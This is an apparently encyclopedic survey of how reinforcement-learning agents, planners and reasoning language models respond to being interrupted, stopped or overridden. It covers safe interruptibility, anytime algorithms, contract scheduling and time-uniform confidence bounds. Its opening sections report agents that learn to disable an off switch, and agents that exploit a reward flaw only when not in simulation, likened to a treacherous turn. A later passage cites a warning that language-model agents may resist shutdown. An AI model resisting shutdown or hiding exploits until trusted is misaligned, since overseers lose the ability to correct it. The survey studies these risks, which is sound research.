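| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the job | Exploits | 2.7 |

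An agent that chose reality and always did the job properly would average 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa first behaved this way only because of how the program broke ties, then learned a policy that earned much less. They estimate that exploiting the flaw in reality earns 3, which is true whenever the supervisor lets it happen. Empirical Sarsa learns that choosing reality leads to poor results, so it stays in simulation. It never learns to link these results to its own behaviour in simulation, because exploiting the flaw there still earns 1 instead of 0.

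Evolution strategies needed far more data but found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation but, in reality, exploits the flaw. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until its supervisor trusts it with higher stakes. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor can tell from their failures that something is wrong with the reward function.

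### The cost of ignoring modifications

An agent that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage to itself. Leike and colleagues tested this with a grid where an agent can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 points on its way to a gold coin worth 50. After drinking, it acts at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update learned to walk around it.

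Q-learning makes this mistake for the same reason that it leaves the off switch alone. It values the state after the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. Langlois and Everitt ran all four algorithms on slightly altered versions of both tests:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
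| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

None of them does the right thing in both tests. (Virtual Sarsa's choice about the off switch also fluctuated during training, which Langlois and Everitt put down to its fixed learning rate.)

A designer can sometimes make a Q-learning agent ignore overrides but adapt to impairments, by recording the executed action during overrides and the agent's chosen action when it is impaired. If the agent records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the modification. If it records the action it chose, Q-learning treats the modification as part of the environment and learns to account for it. The designer must know in advance which modifications are supervision and which are damage, and the software must be able to tell them apart. The method also works only if the modification depends solely on the current state and what the policy does there, which excludes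 a supervisor who simulates the policy's later behavior before deciding whether to intervene.

The number of steps in the learning target can also affect whether an agent ignores overrides. Many deep learning agents use multi-step targets, which add up the rewards of several executed actions before relying on an estimate. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when it used three-step targets, so they restricted it to one step. An engineer who lengthens the target to speed up learning could therefore unknowingly make the agent sensitive to overrides.

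### Several agents learning together

Overriding one agent can bias another that nobody has overridden. In the two-car example, Bob's car sees only that the car ahead sometimes slows down and can't tell whether Adam or that car's own policy is responsible.

El Mhamdi and colleagues needed a new definition for this setting. The 2016 definition requires an agent to approach the optimal policy, but with several learners the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and many algorithms have no guarantee of reaching a good joint outcome. Their alternative, dynamic safe interruptibility, therefore concerns each step of learning. It has two conditions:

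- The probability θ of obeying an override can tend to 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
- Given the current state, the recorded action and all the agents' value tables, the probability of each possible update does not depend on θ.

As with a single agent, Q-learning meets the second condition if every agent sees what all the others do and keeps a separate value for each combination of actions. This makes the tables large. With ten agents that have three actions each, every agent stores 59,049 values per state.

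Agents that record only their own actions fail to ignore overrides, even with Q-learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Overrides push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1. Suppose the second agent prefers 0 but picks at random 10% of the time. Without overrides, it plays 0 in 95% of rounds, so 0 is the right choice for the first agent. If the second agent obeys an override 90% of the time, it plays 0 in only 9.5% of rounds. The first agent then learns that 0 is a bad choice, although the game has not changed.

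The remedy is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was overridden, and to have all of them discard the steps with an override. In the matching game, the second agent again plays 0 in 95% of the remaining rounds. Bob's car would likewise discard the steps in which Adam brakes by hand.

In the earlier two-branch example, deleting data increased the bias because the overrides depended on a chance outcome. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that an override depends on the state and the actions but not on the result of the step. Their proof also requires a reliable signal, an update rule such as Q-learning's and enough exploration. Exploration becomes much harder with more agents, because only steps in which all of them explore at once and none obeys an override count towards the proof's requirement. If three agents each do this independently with probability 0.01,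 such a step occurs on average once in a million.

Even then, overrides influence which states the agents visit, and this can make one of several stable outcomes more likely. El Mhamdi and colleagues also expect problems with neural networks, which may overfit to the states that overrides produce. They suggest training more often on data from periods long after the last override.

### Episodes that end and episodes that someone cuts off

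Programmers of deep reinforcement learning face a related problem whenever they stop an episode early. Simulated walking robots often run for at most 1,000 steps before the program resets them. The robot could have kept walking, but many programs record the reset as if it had fallen over. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this as a common mistake and recommends different targets for a time limit and a fall. Here r is the last reward, s′ is the state the agent had reached and v(s′) is its estimate of the reward still to come under its own policy. The last column assumes that r = 1, γ = 0.99 and v(s′) = 100.

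| What happened | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ended, e.g. the robot fell | r | 1 |
| Someone or something cut it off | r + γ v(s′) | 100 |

With the wrong target, the agent learns to treat a good position as nearly worthless. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from correcting the target, particularly for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that often reach the time limit.

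The same correction applies when an operator halts a robot and resets it. If the program records the halt as a true ending, the robot learns to expect no further reward in places where people stop it, which gives it a reason to avoid them. The second target replaces the rest of the episode with an estimate of how the robot would have continued, much as Safe Sarsa replaces a forced action with one of the agent's own.

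The estimate of v(s′) has to come from other episodes, though. If the operator always stops the robot at the same place, nothing fixes a wrong estimate. The correction is also wrong when the time limit is part of the task, as in a course of treatment with a fixed number of visits.

### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods are a kind of policy search that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. They are now standard for training robots and language models, but there is less theory about how they respond to overrides than about how Q-learning does.

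Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa and evolution strategies on a bandit with three arms that pay 1, 0 and −1. The modification favours whichever arms the policy rarely chooses. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best arm and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies mostly chose the worst arm, so the modification favoured the best one, and earned 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices about equally between the two better arms and earned −0.54, the lowest result. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation for REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

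A common approach is to exclude overridden steps when updating the policy, since the agent did not choose those actions. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that the usual mixture of an agent's policy and an intervention policy removes these steps from the gradient. The agent then learns nothing directly from the steps in which it needed help, so its policy can remain unreliable in those states, which is dangerous if the overrides later stop.

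*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* uses the same exclusion to train simulated drones with PPO, a policy-gradient method. But PPO also trains a critic, a network that predicts future reward, and the critic still learns from the overrides. Its predictions affect the policy's updates for steps before an override, so the drone could in principle learn to avoid situations that lead to overrides. The experiment doesn't test this because the overrides in training started at random times that the drone could not influence.

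An override can harm a drone's performance through its memory, even when its policy no longer changes. In one study, putting the memory from an interrupted flight into an otherwise identical uninterrupted one raised collisions by 4.6%. A single 20-step override made the drone fail in 48% of paired flights where the uninterrupted drone succeeded, compared with about 30% for four 5-step overrides. Wiping the memory after an override made collisions more frequent.

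Telling the network whether a supervisor had replaced its last action, and what action the network had proposed, reduced collisions after the drone regained control from 15% of paired flights to between 4% and 6%. An agent may therefore need information about an override to recover from it, even if its designers don't want the override to change its goals.

Some researchers want overrides to change the policy. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots that have no known reward function and learn from a supervisor's emergency stops. Ignoring the stops would discard the only feedback. But a robot can avoid stops without doing its task. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and an existing method learned to stay away from the ground. The paper's method, which starts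 from a policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task and adjusts it to avoid stops, learned to land.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that a sufficiently capable language-model agent may resist or get around a shutdown to preserve its goals. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests a milder kind of interruption, in which a user changes the request while an agent is partway through a task on the web. Models differed in how quickly they adapted and in how often they eventually fulfilled the new request. Because the agents had already been trained, the test does not measure whether interruptions during training would bias what they learn.

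## Computations that can be stopped at any time

People who stop a program early have to use whatever answer it has at that moment. Computer scientists first studied this problem in programs that compute rather than learn. For example, a delivery company's route planner with a perfect map may still need an hour to find the shortest route, when the driver has to leave in ten minutes.

### Anytime algorithms

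In the late 1980s, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, working on planning under time limits, and Eric Horvitz, working on what he called flexible computation, proposed algorithms whose answers improve the longer they run. Researchers now call these anytime algorithms. The performance profile of such an algorithm gives the quality of its answer as a function of computing time. A route planner's profile might show that its routes are on average 30% longer than the shortest route after one minute, 10% longer after ten minutes and 2% longer after an hour. A driver can use this to decide roughly how long to wait. But the profile is an average over past problems, and today's route could be much worse than the average.

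Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, divided anytime algorithms into two types. An interruptible algorithm can be stopped without warning and still give a usable answer. A contract algorithm must be told its running time in advance and may give nothing useful if stopped before that time is up. For example, a route planner might use the time available to decide how finely to divide the map, then search the whole map for a route at that resolution. If it is stopped halfway through, it has no route.

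Zilberstein's 1996 article *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* lists properties that make an anytime algorithm useful. One is that its answers do not get worse as it runs. A program can ensure this by keeping its best answer so far, but only if it can identify which one is best.

### Turning a contract algorithm into an interruptible one

Contract algorithms are usually easier to design and maintain than interruptible ones, as Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz (2018) point out in *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving*. Russell and Zilberstein showed how to make any contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly and doubling the time each run gets. Runs (or "contracts") of length 1, 2, 4 and 8 finish at times 1, 3, 7 and 15. If someone stops the computer just before time 15, the run of length 8 is unfinished and useless, so the user gets the answer from the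 run of length 4. With the stopping time set in advance, the computer could have spent almost 15 units on a single run.

The acceleration ratio measures this loss. If ℓ(T) is the length of the longest contract that has finished by time T, the ratio of a schedule is the largest value that

T / ℓ(T)

can take or approach at any stopping time after the first contract has finished. The worst moment to stop is always just before a contract finishes:

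| Stop just before time | Longest finished contract | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 31 | 8 | 3.875 |
| 1,023 | 256 | 3.996 |

The ratio approaches 4 but never reaches it. A computer four times as fast would therefore make up for not knowing the stopping time. Without a faster computer, how much the loss matters depends on the performance profile. In a quarter of the time, the algorithm may find nearly the same route or no acceptable route.

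Other growth rates do worse. If each contract is a times as long as the one before, the ratio is a²/(a − 1), which is 4.5 for both a = 1.5 and a = 3. With slow growth, the computer spends too much time on repeated runs, and with fast growth, a stop can waste a very long unfinished run.

No other schedule on one processor can beat 4 either. To see why, suppose a schedule has a ratio of r, and let S_i be the total length of its first i contracts. We can assume that each contract is longer than the last, since a shorter one would add nothing. Just before contract i finishes, the longest finished contract has length S_{i−1} − S_{i−2}, so

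S_i ≤ r (S_{i−1} − S_{i−2}).

Now let q_i = S_i / S_{i−1}, the factor by which contract i increases the total. Dividing by S_{i−1} gives

q_i ≤ r (1 − 1/q_{i−1}).

The right-hand side is smaller than q_{i−1} by q_{i−1} + r/q_{i−1} − r, which is always at least 2√r − r. If r is below 4, this amount is positive, so the growth factor falls by at least that much with every contract. At r = 3.9, the growth factor starts no higher than 3.9 and falls by at least 0.049 each time, so within about 60 contracts it would be below 1 and the total would have to shrink, which is impossible. At r = 4, the growth factor can stay constant only if it equals 2, meaning that the total doubles with each contract.

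Zilberstein's *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* shows how to schedule contracts optimally both with and without statistical information about the deadline. A similar method works for some learning algorithms, which can restart repeatedly with a smaller target error ε each time.

### Several problems at once

A medical system may have to work on several possible diagnoses at the same time, without knowing which one the doctor will ask about. For n problems on m processors, the best possible acceleration ratio is

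(n/m) × ((m + n)/n)^((m + n)/m).

On one processor, the ratio is 4 for one problem, 6.75 for two and about 28.5 for ten. A second processor reduces it to about 2.6 for one problem.

Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz argue that these figures are misleading if the doctor needs all ten answers. The ratio compares the schedule with what someone who knew the stopping time could achieve by spending all the available time on one problem, leaving the other nine unsolved. They propose a measure called deficiency, the largest factor by which someone who knew the stopping time could have lengthened every problem's best finished contract at once. Their schedule has a deficiency of at most 4 for any number of problems and processors.

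### Predicting the stop

Sometimes people can predict when a stop will come. A hospital's diagnostic system, for instance, will probably have to answer shortly before a scheduled operation. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, use such a prediction to shift the schedule so that a contract finishes exactly at the predicted time. The ratio falls to 2 if the prediction is right and never exceeds 4 if it is wrong.

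Suppose the prediction is 60 minutes. The table compares three schedules, assuming that each began with a long series of very short contracts.

| Schedule | Stop at 50 | Stop at 59 | Stop at 60 | Stop at 66 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling, a contract finishes at 60 | 3.33 | 3.93 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 4 |
| Doubling, a contract finishes at 54 | 3.70 | 2.19 | 2.22 | 2.44 | 4 |
| Tripling, a contract finishes at 60 | 3.75 | 4.43 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 4.5 |

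The first schedule finishes a 30-minute contract at minute 60. If the stop comes one minute early, the user gets the answer from a 15-minute contract and loses almost all the benefit of the prediction. A late stop does much less harm. The second schedule includes a six-minute buffer, which makes the result slightly worse when the prediction is exactly right but protects against small errors. Tripling does better if the prediction is right, but its worst case is worse.

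Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* that this fragility is unavoidable. If a schedule achieves a ratio of 2 with a correct prediction and never exceeds 4, its ratio rises to almost 4 after some arbitrarily small error. If the prediction is a list of k possible stopping times, the best guaranteed ratio is 2^(2 − 1/k), or about 2.83 for two times and 3.73 for ten. If the prediction is a probability distribution, a schedule can always achieve a ratio close to 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. This last ratio is the expected stopping time divided by the expected length of the longest finished contract, so it is an average and doesn't hold for every stop.

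More recent work addresses how to choose among schedules with the same worst case. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, compare each schedule with an ideal one over the whole range of possible errors. They also offer cautious users a criterion based only on the worst share of outcomes. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) covers predictions that improve during the run and gives an efficient way to revise the schedule whenever a new prediction arrives.

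### Planners that report how good their answer is

The acceleration ratio is a guarantee about computing time and does not measure how good the answer is. A planner can give the user that information by keeping a lower bound on what its current policy will earn and an upper bound on what any policy could earn.

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) describes a planner of this kind, called HSVI. It plans for agents that cannot see their state and have only noisy observations. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and its policy chooses an action for each belief. The planner is given the transition probabilities, the rewards and how noisy the observations are, so it doesn't have to learn anything.

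In one of their test problems, a rover explores a field of rocks. It earns 10 points for sampling a good rock or leaving the field, and loses 10 for sampling a bad rock. A long-range sensor gives an unreliable reading of whether a rock is good. We can simplify the problem to one rock, which is good with probability 1/2, and a sensor that is right 90% of the time. In this version, moving does not affect the score and there is no discounting.

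A rover that leaves at once earns 10, so 10 is a lower bound. A rover that could see the rock's true quality would earn 20 if the rock was good and 10 if it was bad. That averages 15, and no rover with a noisy sensor can do better. Leaving at once therefore has an optimality gap of at most 5. Next, the planner considers taking one reading and sampling the rock only if the reading is "good". This policy earns

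10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 14.

If someone stops the planner now, it can return this policy and report that the gap is at most 1. It doesn't need to know the best policy to do so. The general argument is that

lower bound ≤ value of the current policy ≤ best possible value ≤ upper bound,

so the gap can be no larger than the difference between the two bounds.

HSVI narrows this difference by following one possible course of events at a time. At each step it takes the action with the highest upper bound, as an optimistic learner does. A planner that always took the action with the highest lower bound could get stuck on a poor action, like the greedy learner, because further work can only raise that bound. HSVI then picks the observation that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. Once it has gone deep enough, it works backwards, updating both bounds.

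The basic version stops when the difference falls below a number the user chooses. Smith and Simmons also give an anytime version, whose target is always slightly below the current difference (95% of it in their experiments), so it never finishes. The difference at the starting belief never grows, so the reported bound never gets worse.

The theory gives only a weak guarantee of how fast the bounds converge. With two actions, two observations, a discount factor of 0.95 and an initial difference of 100 between the bounds, the theoretical limit on the number of updates needed to reduce that difference to 1 is more than 10⁵⁶. Smith and Simmons note that HSVI is much faster in practice, and they applied it to a rover problem with 12,545 states. The bounds are correct whenever the computation stops, but a user can't rely on the difference between them being small by a given time.

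Without discounting, upper bounds may never reach the true values. Suppose an agent can move freely between two rooms and can leave from either for 10 points, and the planner starts with an upper bound of 100 for both rooms. Moving to the other room then seems worth 100, so every update leaves both bounds at 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, they would fall to 90, then 81, and eventually to 10. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) handles the undiscounted case by merging states that form such a loop. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024), which adapts HSVI to problems without discounting, periodically recomputes the upper bounds as a whole.

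The guarantee also depends on the model being correct. If the rover's sensor is really right only 60% of the time, the policy from the example earns 11 points, but the planner still reports at least 14. A learning agent has to estimate its model from data, so its certificates can hold only with high probability.

### Stopping a language model while it reasons

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) they produce is a convenient measure of computing time. A user can cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer. Researchers have measured the average accuracy of these answers on test problems, but these averages are not guarantees. A language model has no equivalent of HSVI's two bounds, so it cannot report a proven limit on the error of its answer.

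In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, first released in October 2025, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. The main results are for Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. All three have downloadable weights, which the test requires because most companies do not let outsiders cut into the reasoning of their closed models. The team first let each model finish a problem, then replayed its reasoning and interrupted it after between 10% and 90% of the original length. They used three kinds of interruption:

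| Interruption | What the team inserted | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | A marker that ends the reasoning, sometimes with the start of a formatted answer | "Leakage": the model goes on reasoning inside its answer |
| Request to hurry | An instruction to answer faster | "Panic": the model drops its reasoning almost at once and answers wrongly |
| Update | A change to the problem | "Self-doubt": the model questions the change and goes on with the old problem |

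After hard stops, the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms. Accuracy generally rose the later the models were stopped, though Magistral sometimes did slightly better when interrupted than when it finished. However, early stops on hard problems led to answers up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, models continued their reasoning in code comments. Someone who stops a model because time has run out may therefore still have to wait. Forcing the model to begin a formatted answer shortened its answers in mathematics but made them less accurate.

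Requests to hurry barely reduced accuracy on easy problems but cut it by up to 30% on hard ones. Most of the additional errors came from panic, which the team defined as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining token allowance. (The paper gives panic's share of these errors as over 90% in one place and up to 80% in another.) A model that habitually writes short reasoning isn't safer. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason in brief drafts raised its panic rate on hard competition problems from 3.8% to 13.1%.

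To test updates, the team altered a condition in each problem, then corrected it while the model was reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Adding a first-person statement that the model had verified the update prevented this drop on the easier mathematics problems, but not on the hardest ones or in programming. In the web tasks of *When Users Change Their Mind*, large models did best when the request changed late, apparently because they could reuse completed work, while smaller models did best when it changed early.

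Some answers can also get worse while the average improves. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) examined ten methods for deciding when a model has reasoned enough, using five models and eight benchmarks, and found that none was consistently the best. When they stopped models at random points, answers switched between right and wrong more often than the randomness of text generation would explain. Much of the reasoning may still be unnecessary. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models write 760 more tokens on average after their answer last changes. Simple stopping rules saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by only 2%. But whether a change is the last one cannot be confirmed until the reasoning ends.

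*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a model's performance profile in one number, the Anytime Index. The researchers stop the model's reasoning at a series of token limits, score the resulting answers, and calculate the area under the curve of score against tokens as a share of the largest possible area. A model that reaches good answers early therefore scores higher than one that reaches them late.

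At each limit, the Anytime Index uses the best score up to that point instead of the current one. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B had an index of 58.2. It scored 43.5% on average over all limits but only 28.4% at the largest, so its accuracy must have fallen as it reasoned for longer. A planner that can compare its answers can keep the best one so far, but a user who stops this model at the largest limit gets 28.4% accuracy.

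### Training models to answer at any budget

Reinforcement learning for language models usually limits the number of tokens in each attempt, and an attempt that reaches the limit without an answer receives no reward. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, found that this limit has a lasting effect on the model. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition mathematics before and after training with an 8,000-token limit.

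| Token limit when tested | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Which model is better depends on when the computation is stopped. Training helped a great deal up to 16,000 tokens, but it also made the model stop improving beyond that point. Testing only at the training limit would have shown the benefit but not the drawback. The same pattern appeared in two other model families. Making a trained model continue after it had answered didn't restore the lost accuracy. The losses were much smaller in science and programming, where shorter reasoning also greatly reduced computing time.

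Part of the improvement at low token limits arises because the test gives unfinished attempts a score of zero, and the original model almost never finished within 4,000 tokens. When the team stopped its reasoning at that point and asked for an answer, its accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points in competition mathematics and by 56.2 points on the science questions, which shows that the model often had a usable answer that the ordinary test didn't count.

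The team then used the same method during training, giving each unfinished attempt up to 120 extra tokens for an answer. This removed most of the harm at high limits, but also most of the benefit at low ones. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model trained with a single limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens worked well at many other limits. The team's result may help explain this, because the method in that paper also forces the reasoning to end and leaves tokens for a solution.

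A more direct approach is to train for many stopping times at once. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, cut each chain of reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, ask for an answer at each point and reward the model for every correct one. If b is the token limit, the training maximises

E[reward for the answer after b tokens],

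where the average runs over questions, chains of reasoning and limits. Reasoning that leads to the right answer early earns more, because the answer is then correct at more of the four points.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested on five sets of problems. The baseline was GRPO, the standard training method.

| Training | Average accuracy over 32 limits | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens |
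|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, reasoning rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| New method, reasoning rewarded equally at all four limits | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Preparing for early stops barely reduced performance at the full limit. Rewarding the reasoning at all four limits accounts for only 1.1 of the 3 points gained over GRPO. The version in the third row already gains the other 1.9 points. It uses a less noisy training signal than GRPO and learns to write answers from reasoning cut off at any of the four limits. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) builds on this work by changing the mix of limits during training.

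*BudgetThinker* (2025) takes the contract approach, using special tokens to give the model its limit while it reasons. This suits a service that sets the limit itself, but not a user who may stop the model without warning. Qi and colleagues' model does not need to be given the limit.

Even so, their training maximises average performance across limits, and a model with a good average can still do badly at one limit. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that performing well at every limit is a stronger requirement. They cite SpeedBoost, a 2012 method that combines many simple predictors into one. Under certain assumptions, the combined predictor is guaranteed to come close to the best predictor for each time limit, a guarantee that their own method lacks.

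## What regret and PAC bounds say about the policy held at a stop

Unlike a planner such as HSVI, a learning agent has to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards. The usual guarantees for such estimates assume that nobody used the data to decide when to stop. Operators break this assumption by halting learning once an agent's results look good enough.

### Stopping when the result looks good

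A 95% confidence interval misses the true value in 5% of samples, provided that the experimenter fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who recomputes the interval as data arrive adds a new chance of a miss at every check, and stopping at a striking result selects for the misses. Medical statisticians met this problem in trials that compare two treatments. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the probability that a test with a 5% error rate finds a difference at least once when the treatments are equally good:

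| Checks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 53% | 100% |

The last column means that anyone who keeps checking long enough can get a significant result even when there is no effect. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) make the same point in *Always Valid Inference* about website experiments, where users can watch the test all day on a dashboard. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which respondents chose at random between fictional political candidates. In about 35% of these surveys, checking after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, led to a false finding that a candidate's home region mattered.

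A stricter test at each check solves the problem if the experimenter knows the number of checks in advance. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's result that ten checks at a threshold of 1.07% keep the overall error rate at 5%. Like a contract algorithm, this method needs a schedule, which an operator who may stop a learner at any moment doesn't have.

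If a power cut stops the agent after episode 500, an ordinary confidence interval for 500 episodes is still valid, because the timing of the power cut didn't depend on the data. The interval may not be valid if the data influenced when the agent was stopped.

### Intervals that hold at all times at once

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that this is equivalent to having a correct interval at the moment of stopping, with the same probability, under every possible stopping rule. The operator's reasons then no longer matter. For observations whose noise has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation 1, one of their sequences is

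average ± 1.7 √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of observations so far. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.40 after 100 observations and 0.042 after 10,000. An ordinary interval has margins of 0.20 and 0.020, so the freedom to stop at any time roughly doubles the width. In the simulated surveys, intervals of this general kind kept false alarms below 5%.

The survey method relies on a large-sample approximation. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes sequences that rely on this kind of approximation from those that are valid at every sample size. A learning agent usually needs the second kind, because it may have visited some states only a few times.

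The term ln ln n grows slowly, from 1.5 at n = 100 to 2.6 at a million. A cruder method would give each sample size n a share of δ proportional to 1/n². These shares have a finite sum, but the margin then contains ln n. Giving each sample size its own share is wasteful because the averages after 1,000 and 1,001 observations are almost the same, so if one falls outside its margin, the other nearly always does too. Grouping the sample sizes into blocks, each twice as long as the last, means dividing δ among only about log₂ n blocks, which reduces ln n to ln ln n.

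No method can improve on this rate. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of an average repeatedly returns to about √(2 ln ln n / n) standard deviations, however long the experiment runs, so a sequence of intervals that shrinks faster will eventually miss the true mean. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) points out that intervals that are narrower late must be wider early, since the whole run shares a single failure probability.

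### Regret

The regret after T episodes is the sum of the optimality gaps so far:

R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average gap tends to 0. In the worst case, the best achievable growth is proportional to √T. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, analyse UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm for episodic tasks. With S states, A actions, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, its regret is with high probability at most about

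√(SAH³T) + S²AH³,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, both terms equal 300,000 after 3 million episodes, which is an average gap of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 30,000 episodes, the bound is 330,000. That is more than the 300,000 an agent would lose by using the worst conceivable policy every time, so the bound is empty at that stage. Later algorithms aim to remove this initial cost.

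UCB-VI in this form also needs the total number of episodes in advance, because its bonuses depend on that number. It is therefore a contract algorithm, although running it repeatedly on a doubling schedule can make it interruptible.

Suppose someone stops the agent after episode k and keeps its policy. The gap of that policy cannot exceed the total regret, but this bound is of little use because √k soon exceeds the largest possible gap. Consider an agent whose gap is 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 in all the others. The bad episodes become rarer but never stop happening. The agent's regret after T episodes never exceeds √T, which is an excellent rate. After a million episodes its average gap is 0.001, yet the policy it used in episode 1,000,000 has a gap of 1.

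Dann and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that a regret bound can't rule out infinitely many bad episodes if it grows without limit, however slowly. For example, a hospital algorithm with an optimal regret bound could give the worst treatment to infinitely many patients.

Dann and colleagues also prove that any learner, contrived or not, must keep returning to the worse arm if its expected regret grows more slowly than T on every two-armed bandit. Suppose that arm 1 wins with probability 0.55 and arm 2 with probability 0.5, and that a learner always abandons arm 2 for good after at most 20 pulls. In a second bandit, arm 1 is unchanged but arm 2 is better, winning with probability 0.6. Any single result from arm 2 is at most 1.25 times as likely in the first bandit as in the second, so any series of 20 results is at most 1.25²⁰, or about 87, times as likely. The learner therefore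 abandons arm 2 in the second bandit with probability at least 1/87. When it does, it loses an average of 0.05 per episode from then on, so its expected regret grows in proportion to T.

### Drawing a past policy at random

Regret does limit how common bad policies are. At most R(T)/ε of the first T episodes can have a gap above ε, so a policy drawn at random from all those used so far is probably a good one. Its expected gap is exactly

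R(T)/T.

For the agent that fails at the square numbers, this is 0.001 after a million episodes, even though its latest policy is certain to be bad. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) converts a regret bound into a PAC guarantee in this way. By Markov's inequality, the drawn policy has a gap of at most three times the average with probability at least 2/3.

The program can store one policy instead of all of them. At each episode k, it replaces the stored policy with the current one with probability 1/k. Each policy used so far is then equally likely to be the stored one, so the program has a usable policy whenever it is stopped.

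If the gap falls smoothly, a policy drawn at random from past episodes is not much worse than the current one. Regret of c√T corresponds to a current gap of about c/(2√T), while the random draw has an expected gap of c/√T, twice as large. But if a learner has a gap of 1 for 1,000 episodes and then finds the best policy, a random draw after 2,000 episodes picks a policy with a gap of 1 half the time.

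Using Markov's inequality to guarantee a small gap with high confidence takes many episodes. Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the average gap must fall to εδ for this method to give a gap of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Since the average falls like 1/√T, the number of episodes grows like 1/δ². For δ = 0.05, that is a factor of 400, compared with a factor of ln(1/δ), or about 3, for algorithms designed for the purpose.

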